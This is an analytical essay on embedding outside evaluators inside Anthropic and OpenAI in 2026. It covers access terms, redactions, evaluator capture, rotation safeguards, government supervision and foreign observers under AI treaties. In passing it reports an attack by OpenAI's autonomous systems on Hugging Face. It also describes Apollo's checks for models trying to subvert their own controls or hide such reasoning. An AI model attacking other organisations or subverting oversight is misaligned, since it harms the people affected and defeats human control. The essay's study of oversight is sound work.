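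He cited as a precedent the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, such as Carmen Segarra, whom the New York Fed placed at Goldman Sachs. But the New York Fed is a public authority with legal powers over banks, while METR is a private organisation that Anthropic invited in.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made a similar promise on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He made it after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, another AI company (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also posted in favour of embedding outside organisations.

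Anthropic and other companies then pledged more formally, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That wording is much weaker than Amodei's or Altman's pledge, because a company could satisfy it by hiring an outside firm to run tests, without giving anyone a desk or access to internal systems.

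On 18 September Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards, partly by trying to break them. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluators, although it said when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). A pool would resemble the central fund that paid the auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

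More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed some that day in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Some signatories, including Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff, work for organisations that now have evaluators inside the companies, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

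The letter asks companies to let in several evaluation organisations and to let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff. It also asks that evaluators be able to speak promptly and directly to the company's board. It calls for protecting them from retaliation through safeguards against lawsuits and funding that continues even if their conclusions are unflattering.

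OpenAI published its own expectations four days later. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the company's seven principles for outside assessors include giving it time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them. This is sensible for a flaw that a criminal could exploit, but it also means the company learns of a finding before the public does.

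### METR moves into Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, along with company equipment and a place to work. Their access is nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

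Anthropic can still have parts of that analysis removed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that this right covers certain sensitive findings, and Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) calls the exceptions limited. How limited they are depends on what Anthropic considers sensitive.

Anthropic says it won't publish some information about its systems because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It wants evaluators to examine this material and tell the public what they conclude. It also wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does.

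It also set conditions for independence. Evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August.

Besides METR, Anthropic uses Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators, and it was in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, not just access.

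### What METR concluded and what it had to leave out

METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic on 5 November. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company from 12 August, well before the October announcement, to 29 October. They held around 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

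The assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The worry is that AI systems could eventually build more powerful successors on their own, and development could then become too fast for people to control.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused most of the speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, but was substantially uncertain about this.

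The published estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025:

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
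| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR offers two possible reasons why the last figure is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

The benchmarks were only part of the evidence, and readers can't judge most of the rest. Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the confidential information "could accelerate other AI developers".

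For the November assessment, METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether important findings depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know that a great deal is missing. The Frontier Risk Report was less open, because METR mentioned redactions there only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

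The missing evidence matters because outside experts, who can't examine it, might have reached a different conclusion. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

METR's access allowed it to check what Anthropic had told the public. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible.

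METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The calculation used figures from the private report, so an outsider with only the public report could not have made that correction.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

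The findings spread quickly, though not always with their qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised them as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's estimate for well-specified tasks. The commentator Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the assessment had led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner. NPR reported that it had prompted calls for new regulation.

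Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing evidence. She conceded that this would make METR's findings hard for outsiders to check, and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

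### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. It chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and gave each a different task. Depending on the task, they can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code, training data and checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training).

Apollo has the longest stay with a stated length. Six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that a model might try to subvert the controls on itself or on its successors. To do this, they will examine four claims:

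1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests don't provoke it.
3. Models haven't attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model were reasoning about it, someone could detect that reasoning.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

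Stricter rules apply to what employees say. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system failed for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. These rules keep rumours out of the report, but they make it harder to publish a true account of an event that left no written record.

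Apollo's researchers can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This might well deter an employee with a complaint about the company from approaching them.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a shorter and narrower assignment. From early December it will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating by its models, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It can work with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and read their raw chains of thought. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and a workspace, but Transluce takes no payment.

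OpenAI had to approve the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If they want more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so a refusal does at least some harm to OpenAI's reputation.

Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models. But it will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes there. The committee may therefore learn of a danger in an unreleased model that the public won't hear about from Transluce.

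METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. METR can test checkpoints from the run and read records of what the model did and what OpenAI's monitors flagged. It sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring systems.

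Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study what happens inside the models as they train. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to make improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

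OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on disclosing conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and how long evaluators wait before publishing.

### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics soon complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assignments were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging system OpenAI's staff use. She considers interviews important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

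Tomek Korbak made a similar objection. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, until the company fired him and two other safety employees. Korbak argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He thought OpenAI was quietly backing away from a promise it should not have made. He may hold a grudge against the company, but he knows better than most people what outside investigators need.

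OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad's description and the criticism can both be true, because evaluators can have deep access in one area and none in others. METR, for instance, can examine one training run in considerable detail without learning much about an unrelated part of the company. The best evidence on whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise comes from Transluce, which describes its own access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

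OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord instead. Mowshowitz finds this plausible and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. He objects that OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and he hopes the pilot will lead to broader access.

### The terms compared

The table sets three of the arrangements beside the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter.

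| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | AI Evaluator Forum's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | METR | Apollo | Transluce | An organisation that no leading AI company owns or governs |
| **Support from the host** | Equipment and workspace; free use of models but no payment for the November assessment | Tools and computing power | Computing power, devices and workspace; no payment | No payment that depends on the findings |
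| **Length** | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks | No minimum |
| **Access** | Nearly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Selected models, records and staff | A handful of models and selected tests | That of senior employees doing comparable work |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can redact but not veto | OpenAI can request redactions; employees' statements need confirmation | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Full editorial control, with redaction only to protect certain interests |
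| **What it can do about a danger** | Publish its assessment | Publish two reports | Publish a report and inform a board committee | Publish and speak directly to the board |
| **Who can end it** | Anthropic, according to Gyges | Ends after four months | Ends after six weeks | Companies must not retaliate over findings |

Anthropic's arrangement comes closest to the letter on access. The letter allows companies to protect intellectual property, security and public safety, but only people who have seen the evidence Anthropic redacted can judge whether all of it falls under those headings. OpenAI's ban on publishing anything about internal-only models is broader than the letter allows, because a company may withhold particular sensitive details but not a whole class of findings. The rule that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved employees also conflicts with the letter's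 call for "candid and direct" private conversations with relevant staff.

The letter does not ask for evaluators to have the power to stop a training run or block a release, and Transluce's terms include no such power. A resident nuclear inspector can't personally close a plant over a safety problem either, but reports to an agency that can. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious danger has to persuade the company to act, or publish enough to make someone else act.

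Nuclear plants also can't remove their resident inspectors, because federal regulations guarantee the inspectors' access. The AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily. Gyges argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had over it. The question of continued access will come up soon at OpenAI, since Transluce's six weeks there end in January. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but haven't finalised the details.

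## Will evaluators inside AI companies side with their hosts?

An evaluator who needs the host's permission to return has a reason not to offend it. Critics add that many evaluators know the companies' staff socially, and that some will want jobs there later. Defenders reply that METR, the most prominent evaluator, is funded by donations, declares its conflicts of interest and has published findings awkward for its host.

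Nobody has yet measured whether embedded evaluators grow lenient, and METR's long stay at Anthropic began only in August. The evidence so far is what evaluators have disclosed about themselves, a few published assessments and the record of inspectors in older fields.

### Friends, access and future jobs

METR acknowledges that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", in a passage that Gyges quotes. It was also working from Constellation, a shared research centre that houses some of those employees. Some METR evaluators may therefore have known Anthropic's staff for years before getting desks at the company.

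Gyges thinks this admission understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the audited firm would generally count as conflicted, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to step aside under that standard. On this view "capture" is the wrong word, because METR never had the independence that capture takes away. If that's right, limiting how long METR's people stay at Anthropic would achieve little, and the remedy would be to send evaluators from outside METR.

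Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR takes no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens (the units in which the companies sell the use of their models), which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND that had been funded by Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits. Coefficient Giving's own main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the $10 million was meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof.

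The tokens matter more than the donor chain because METR uses them in its daily research and the companies can stop supplying them. A funder two steps away would find it hard to punish METR for a harsh report, and nothing suggests that this one has tried.

Access to models matters most. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, reports that unnamed insiders at evaluation organisations said they would lose access if they publicly opposed the companies. This evidence is second-hand, and the essay ends by suggesting ControlAI as a better use of donors' money.

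METR's own account is better evidence. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected its judgement calls as well as the option to withdraw silently. It set a "relatively high bar" for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

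METR mentions cutting only weak claims that were unflattering to the host. Cutting weak and marginal claims is ordinary editing, but a fair editor would cut the flattering ones too. METR stands by its conclusions, and a reader has no particular reason to think they are wrong. Still, the small concessions it describes all favour the host, and it made them before any evaluators were based inside the company.

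The job market creates a further temptation, because almost anyone good enough to evaluate OpenAI is good enough to work there. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and METR has hired an economist who was most recently a data scientist at OpenAI (*November 2025 progress report*, 2025). People also move the other way, and the ControlAI adviser knew of one Apollo employee who had left for Google DeepMind. In a fundraising post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes explained that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading AI companies, and to compete with the "skyrocketing" pay there.

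One reader of the ControlAI essay objected that financial regulators also recruit from Wall Street, because few other people understand finance. The reader thought critics should point to bad decisions by evaluators instead of inferring them from friendships and past jobs. Makkai and Braithwaite's nursing home study supports this objection, since inspectors' backgrounds and job hopes did little to explain how strictly they enforced the rules. But those inspectors worked for a government, and nursing homes could not stop them from coming back.

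### What protects evaluators now

METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. Its current rules bar donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR was less strict when Barnes wrote her post. It was open to such donations as long as they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding. She conceded then that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

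METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. Apollo Research also has a policy, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) calls for the evaluation field to model itself on larger, well-established industries.

Disclosing a friendship helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it doesn't remove any bias the friendship causes. The NRC can respond by posting the inspector somewhere else. METR has few substitutes to send, because it has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and six of them already have access to Anthropic.

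Paying evaluators well makes a job with the host somewhat less tempting. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. But base salary doesn't include shares, and an employee's shares in a fast-growing AI company could be worth far more than the salary.

The best evidence in METR's favour is its conduct. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions during its checks. In November, when Anthropic no longer had that veto, METR disclosed the scale of the redactions and disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. It made both points more bluntly than an evaluator anxious to please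 would have.

METR disagreed with Anthropic on smaller points but agreed that the overall risk was low, which may well be true. But one would expect the same pattern from an honest evaluator whose host is behaving well and from a slightly captured one. Outsiders can't tell which METR is without the missing evidence.

Short stays and multiple evaluators protect against capture less than they seem to. An evaluator who stays six weeks or four months has less time to make friends at the company, but some of the friendships already exist, and one supervisor at the New York Fed reported seeing capture set in within three weeks. The evaluator also soon has to negotiate the next stay. In that respect, an organisation on a six-week pilot is worse off than a nuclear resident in year nine, who never has to ask the plant for anything, and is closer to the Gujarat auditors, who needed the plants they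 audited to hire them again.

With several evaluators, the public doesn't depend on any single one, but a company can more easily drop a strict one. Anthropic, for example, can't veto METR's findings, but it can decide who carries out the next assessment.

### Would a government mandate help?

One proposed answer is for the US government to require AI companies to admit outside evaluators, who would investigate incidents and permanently monitor each company. The evaluators would remain in the private sector but could communicate directly with government officials.

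Advocates prefer this to sending civil servants because the government has too few people with the skills, and because its departments are still fighting over who runs AI policy. They also think that company staff already talk to METR but would go quiet if an official joined their messaging channel. They are uneasy about placing government officials inside private companies at all.

They argue that the danger of capture is greatest now, while companies choose whether to undergo evaluation. An evaluator whose access came from the government could be more adversarial, even if it lost some of the host's goodwill. The Gujarat experiment supports this argument, since the auditors there became far more honest once the plants no longer chose or paid them. For this to work, the mandate would have to cover the choice of evaluator as well as the duty to admit one, because a company that could choose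 its evaluator could still pick a friendly one.

The rapport that gets staff to talk is also the main source of the risk, which complicates the argument. If evaluators use their new security to become tougher, some staff may stop confiding in them. That loss may be acceptable, because a mandate could also give evaluators a right to documents, and that access wouldn't depend on rapport.

Advocates concede that social capture would remain an open problem. Rotating evaluators and building up more evaluation organisations would help, but the evaluators would still have blind spots, so the government would need its own experts to watch them. That would bring back part of the shortage of experts the plan was meant to avoid. Overseeing evaluators should take fewer experts than replacing them, but the FAA also thought a small office could supervise Boeing's designees.

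### Supervision by civil servants

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that public servants supervise the developers. His model is bank supervision, in which supervisors have wide powers to gather information and discretion about how to act on it.

A law would first bar companies from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start with regular reports from each company. They could then ask for internal documents, interview staff at any level and sit in on meetings. At first they might only pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence.

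Michael Bennett builds on this in *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*. He wants continuous supervision, with frequent reports, automatic data feeds and occasional deep investigations, because the worst dangers may arise long before a release, while a company is using its newest model in its own research. He also wants each company to have its own team of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 dedicated staff for each of the eight most important bank holding companies. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had the equivalent of two and a half staff. Fees on the companies could pay for the teams, as is standard in finance.

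Bennett thinks evaluators don't necessarily need a permanent desk at the company. Britain's bank regulators mostly manage without one, and he expects AI to resemble banking more than nuclear power because so much of the evidence is on computers. He would still have evaluators do any detailed examination of a model's inner workings at the company's offices, so that nobody has to take a copy of the model away.

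Both writers accept that supervision carries a serious risk of capture. Wills worries most about companies that can pay far more than the government. Bennett thinks capture is worse under supervision than under other kinds of regulation, because supervisors choose what to investigate and how severely to respond, much of it in secret. He defends supervision by arguing that less intrusive regulators would know even less. That is reasonable, but a captured supervisor with a lot of information may reassure the public more than an ignorant one would, and so do more harm.

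Bennett argues that teams couldn't build up deep knowledge of a company if they moved frequently, yet the first safeguard on the list he endorses is moving them. How serious this conflict is depends on how long it takes to get to know an AI company.

### How long an evaluator needs

Suppose an evaluator takes three months to learn how a host works and is fully informed from then on. The share of the stay spent fully informed is its length minus three months, divided by its length. For a four-month stay, that is one month out of four, or 25 percent.

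The three-month figure is an assumption. Nuclear residents told GAO that they generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant, so the table also shows those figures.

| Length of stay | 3 months to learn | 1 year to learn | 2 years to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 years | 96% | 86% | 71% |
| 10 years | 97.5% | 90% | 80% |

Under the three-month assumption, extending an evaluator's stay from four months to a year triples the informed share, while extending a nuclear resident's stay from seven years to ten adds about one percentage point. The case for longer stays is therefore much stronger at AI companies than at nuclear plants.

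Even if a resident needs two years to learn a plant, extending a tour from seven years to ten only raises the share of it spent knowing the plant from about 71 to 80 percent. The NRC therefore can't justify the ten-year limit mainly by what inspectors learn, though its main concern was staffing. Keeping inspectors from leaving early would do more to increase that share. In the 1990s a complete tour probably lasted three or four years, and going from three years to four raises the share from 33 to 50 percent, roughly twice the gain from going from seven to ten.

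The calculation undervalues short visits with a narrow purpose. METR was inside Anthropic for about 11 weeks before its November assessment, less than the assumed learning time, and still found that a published figure needed correcting. It had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before and was asking one main question. Transluce's six weeks may likewise be enough to review a particular set of tests. They wouldn't be enough to find out which tests OpenAI should be running but isn't, because that requires knowing the company.

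The calculation also overstates the benefit of long stays. A reactor changes little from year to year, but an AI company may replace its best model, its training methods and half its monitoring within a year. An evaluator there has to keep learning, so the true share would be noticeably below 96 percent.

The calculation also counts only knowledge. If evaluators become more lenient over time, the best time to move one is when another month would do more harm through leniency than good through added understanding. Nobody knows when that is for AI companies. If leniency takes years to develop, an evaluator can stay for about a year and gain most of the knowledge with little risk. If it takes three weeks, no limit will help, because the evaluator would become lenient before learning much.

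The organisation doesn't have to replace everyone at once, either. If a team of six replaced one member every two months, each person would spend a year inside, and only one or two at a time would still be learning their way around.

### Trying Wills's safeguards on AI

Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025), lists measures used in other regulated industries to guard against capture. Bennett quotes the list and believes an AI supervisor could "straightforwardly borrow" from it. Some items would transfer easily, but rotation, the first on the list, would not.

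Wills suggests moving supervisors between institutions at least every five years. That limit is far too long for AI companies, since five years is almost the entire history of Anthropic, founded in 2021. The US has 54 nuclear power plants by Bennett's count, but only three to six frontier AI companies. An evaluator who spent a year at each of three companies would return to the first after two years away. That may be tolerable, because the FDA study found no extra risk when another investigator had inspected the plant in between.

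Trade secrets are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic would be unlikely to welcome an evaluator who was about to move to OpenAI, knowing the evidence Anthropic had kept out of METR's report. Moving people between embedded work and other research would avoid this, but if METR replaced its six evaluators at Anthropic every year, it would need 30 people over five years, nearly its whole present staff. Evaluators who moved from Anthropic's office to Constellation might also still see Anthropic's staff there.

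The same problem weakens the second item on the list, doing work off-site. In principle AI suits off-site work very well, since an evaluator can read logs and query a model from anywhere, and one in another city would feel less social pressure from the host's staff. But an evaluator who works off-site in a building that the host's employees also use misses the casual conversations inside the company and still keeps the friendships.

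A cooling-off period of several years before an evaluator could join a supervised company would directly address the hope of a job there. If it covered only the current host, evaluators could still hope to work for one of the other companies. Extending it to all of them would shut evaluators out of most of the best jobs in their field while their skills went out of date, and many good candidates would refuse the post or want extra pay. A government could write the rule into law and fund the extra pay. A nonprofit that already struggles to match the companies' pay would probably have to settle for a shorter bar covering only the host. For moves in the other direction, it could more easily adopt the NRC's old rule and keep new recruits away from the company they have just left.

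The next safeguard is to carry out the same examination at several companies at once. METR's Frontier Risk Report came close by putting the same questions to four companies. But METR tried not to invite comparisons, which removed much of the benefit, because leniency towards one host is easiest to see when compared with the treatment of another. In a bolder version, METR and Apollo would each run the same tests at both Anthropic and OpenAI. If each team rated its own host as safer than the other team did, that would be good evidence of leniency. This safeguard is the most promising on the list, and it needs no new law, only the companies' consent and an evaluator willing to publish the comparison.

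Wills also recommends overlapping supervisors, so that a company would have to win over more than one. OpenAI has four outside organisations, but their tasks are mostly separate, so Transluce would be unlikely to notice if Apollo went easy on something outside Transluce's assignment. Anthropic's use of both METR and Accenture is potentially more useful because their likely biases differ. METR has friends at Anthropic but takes no fee, while Accenture is paid and probably has fewer friends there. If both independently found the same safeguard adequate, neither friendship nor money would easily explain the result. However, this would require their assignments to overlap, and Anthropic chose both of them.

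Redactions make peer review difficult, because a reviewer who sees only METR's published assessment can check the reasoning but not the evidence. A useful reviewer would need the same access as the evaluator. Gyges suggests a more modest step, that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The accountants wouldn't need to see any training secrets, and METR could arrange the review without anyone's permission. It wouldn't show whether METR's judgements were sound, but it would replace a good deal of rumour with facts.

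Hiring for intellectual diversity would mean recruiting people who haven't spent their careers around AI companies, such as bank examiners or accident investigators. They would be suspicious of different things and have different friends. They would also miss things, as the Davis-Besse residents did when they didn't know what rust-coloured acid meant. Pairing them with specialists seems better than hiring only one group.

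The last item, a devil's advocate, requires the fewest resources. One member of the team would argue that the host is more dangerous than the draft report concludes. A permanent post would be a lot for a team of two and a half people, but one member could take the role for the final week. The role could become a ritual in which a colleague recites objections that nobody expects to change anything. The advocate's case would have more influence if the team had to publish it next to its own conclusions.

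### What a nuclear inspector can rely on

A resident nuclear inspector works from written requirements, so a second inspector can often check whether the first let something pass. Bennett points out that nuclear power and finance also have widely accepted measures of risk, such as the expected frequency of damage to a reactor's core, while AI researchers don't agree on how to measure a model's safety. He sees this as a reason to prefer flexible supervisors to fixed rules, and he may be right. But flexibility also makes leniency harder to detect. METR and Anthropic had much of the same evidence about the warning threshold and interpreted it differently. If a third team had sided with Anthropic, nobody could have said whether METR was too strict or the other two were too lenient.

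Embedded evaluators also lack the regulator's legal powers that a resident inspector can fall back on, and this could make them more lenient. An evaluator who can't order a change has to keep the people who can make it willing to listen, and will be tempted to object only to the most important problems. Outsiders can't tell this restraint from leniency, and over time it may turn into leniency.

The last difference is what evaluators believe before they arrive. The ControlAI adviser complains that evaluation organisations start from the assumption that companies may continue until someone shows that a particular system is dangerous, and would put the burden of proof on the companies instead. An evaluator who shares the companies' assumption can report every test result honestly and still never ask whether the training run should have started.

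Sharing that assumption isn't capture. NRC inspectors presumably accept that nuclear plants should exist, and one who wanted them all shut would fail the agency's test of objectivity, which rules out antagonism as well as partiality. But Congress and the commissioners set the rules on acceptable risk in public, rather than leaving inspectors to decide. With AI, the companies and the people they invite in still make much of that decision. Anthropic says it wants embedded evaluators to identify its blind spots, which is hard for people who trained in the same places, read the same papers and worry about the same dangers as its staff.

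Rotating evaluators would do nothing about this, because the replacements would probably come from the same circle. A more useful test would be to recruit a second team from outside that circle, give both teams the same private evidence, and have each write down its conclusions before seeing the other's. Someone could then check any factual disagreements, while disagreements about which questions to ask would show the public what the first team had been taking for granted.

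## Would observers sent by a foreign state be any different?

Two rival states might agree not to train AI models above a certain size, and each might let the other's observers live and work in its AI laboratories to show that it is complying. No state is publicly doing this, so the best evidence comes from earlier cases: diplomats, the Soviet and American inspectors who lived beside each other's missile plants, and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

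Capture would matter more for a foreign observer than for a resident inspector at a nuclear plant. Even a somewhat captured inspector gets some faults repaired, whereas a foreign observer's purpose is to reassure the rival state that sent them. A clean report does that only if the rival thinks the observer would have reported a breach.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the host is breaking its promise, and the observer raises a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the host is keeping it. The IAEA's glossary sets the same rate, according to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025).

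In 1,000 such situations, the host would be cheating in 200 and honest in 800. The observer would send a clean report in 760 of the honest cases. An observer who reports 80 percent of breaches would also send a clean report in 40 of the 200 cases of cheating, so 40 of the 800 clean reports would be wrong. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a breach from 20 percent to 5 percent.

An observer who would report only 30 percent of breaches sends a clean report in 140 of the dishonest cases. That makes 140 of the 900 clean reports wrong, so after a clean report the chance of a breach falls only to about 16 percent.

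In general, if p is the starting chance of a breach, d the share of breaches the observer would report and f the false alarm rate, the chance of a breach after a clean report is:

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table applies this to other kinds of observer, with made-up rates, and adds what an alarm would tell the rival.

| Observer | Breaches reported | False alarms | Chance of a breach after a clean report | Chance of a breach after an alarm |
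|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| Equally likely to be reliable or captured | 55% | 5% | 11% | 73% |
| Captured | 30% | 5% | 16% | 60% |
| Hostile | 90% | 30% | 3% | 43% |
| Learns nothing | 5% | 5% | 20% | 20% |

If the rival can't tell whether its observer is reliable or captured, a clean report lowers the chance that the host is cheating only to 11 percent. Suspicion alone can therefore reduce the reassurance an honest host gets by over a third, so a host that is keeping its promise should want an observer known to be difficult.

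Regular reports help less than one might expect, because an observer who has decided that an odd-looking training run is innocent will probably think so next month too, though a replacement might not. If an observer catches 30 percent of breaches, five clean reports in a row would bring the chance of a breach down to about 5 percent, but only if each report had an independent chance of catching it.

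### Loyal to home, dependent on the host

Foreign observers are probably less prone to capture than domestic inspectors. Their government sends them because it distrusts the host, and it provides their pay, promotions and pension. Taking a job at the host's laboratory, which may tempt a private evaluator, would look like defection. That removes most of the risk of material capture. They should also identify less with their hosts, though AI researchers from rival states may have studied at the same universities.

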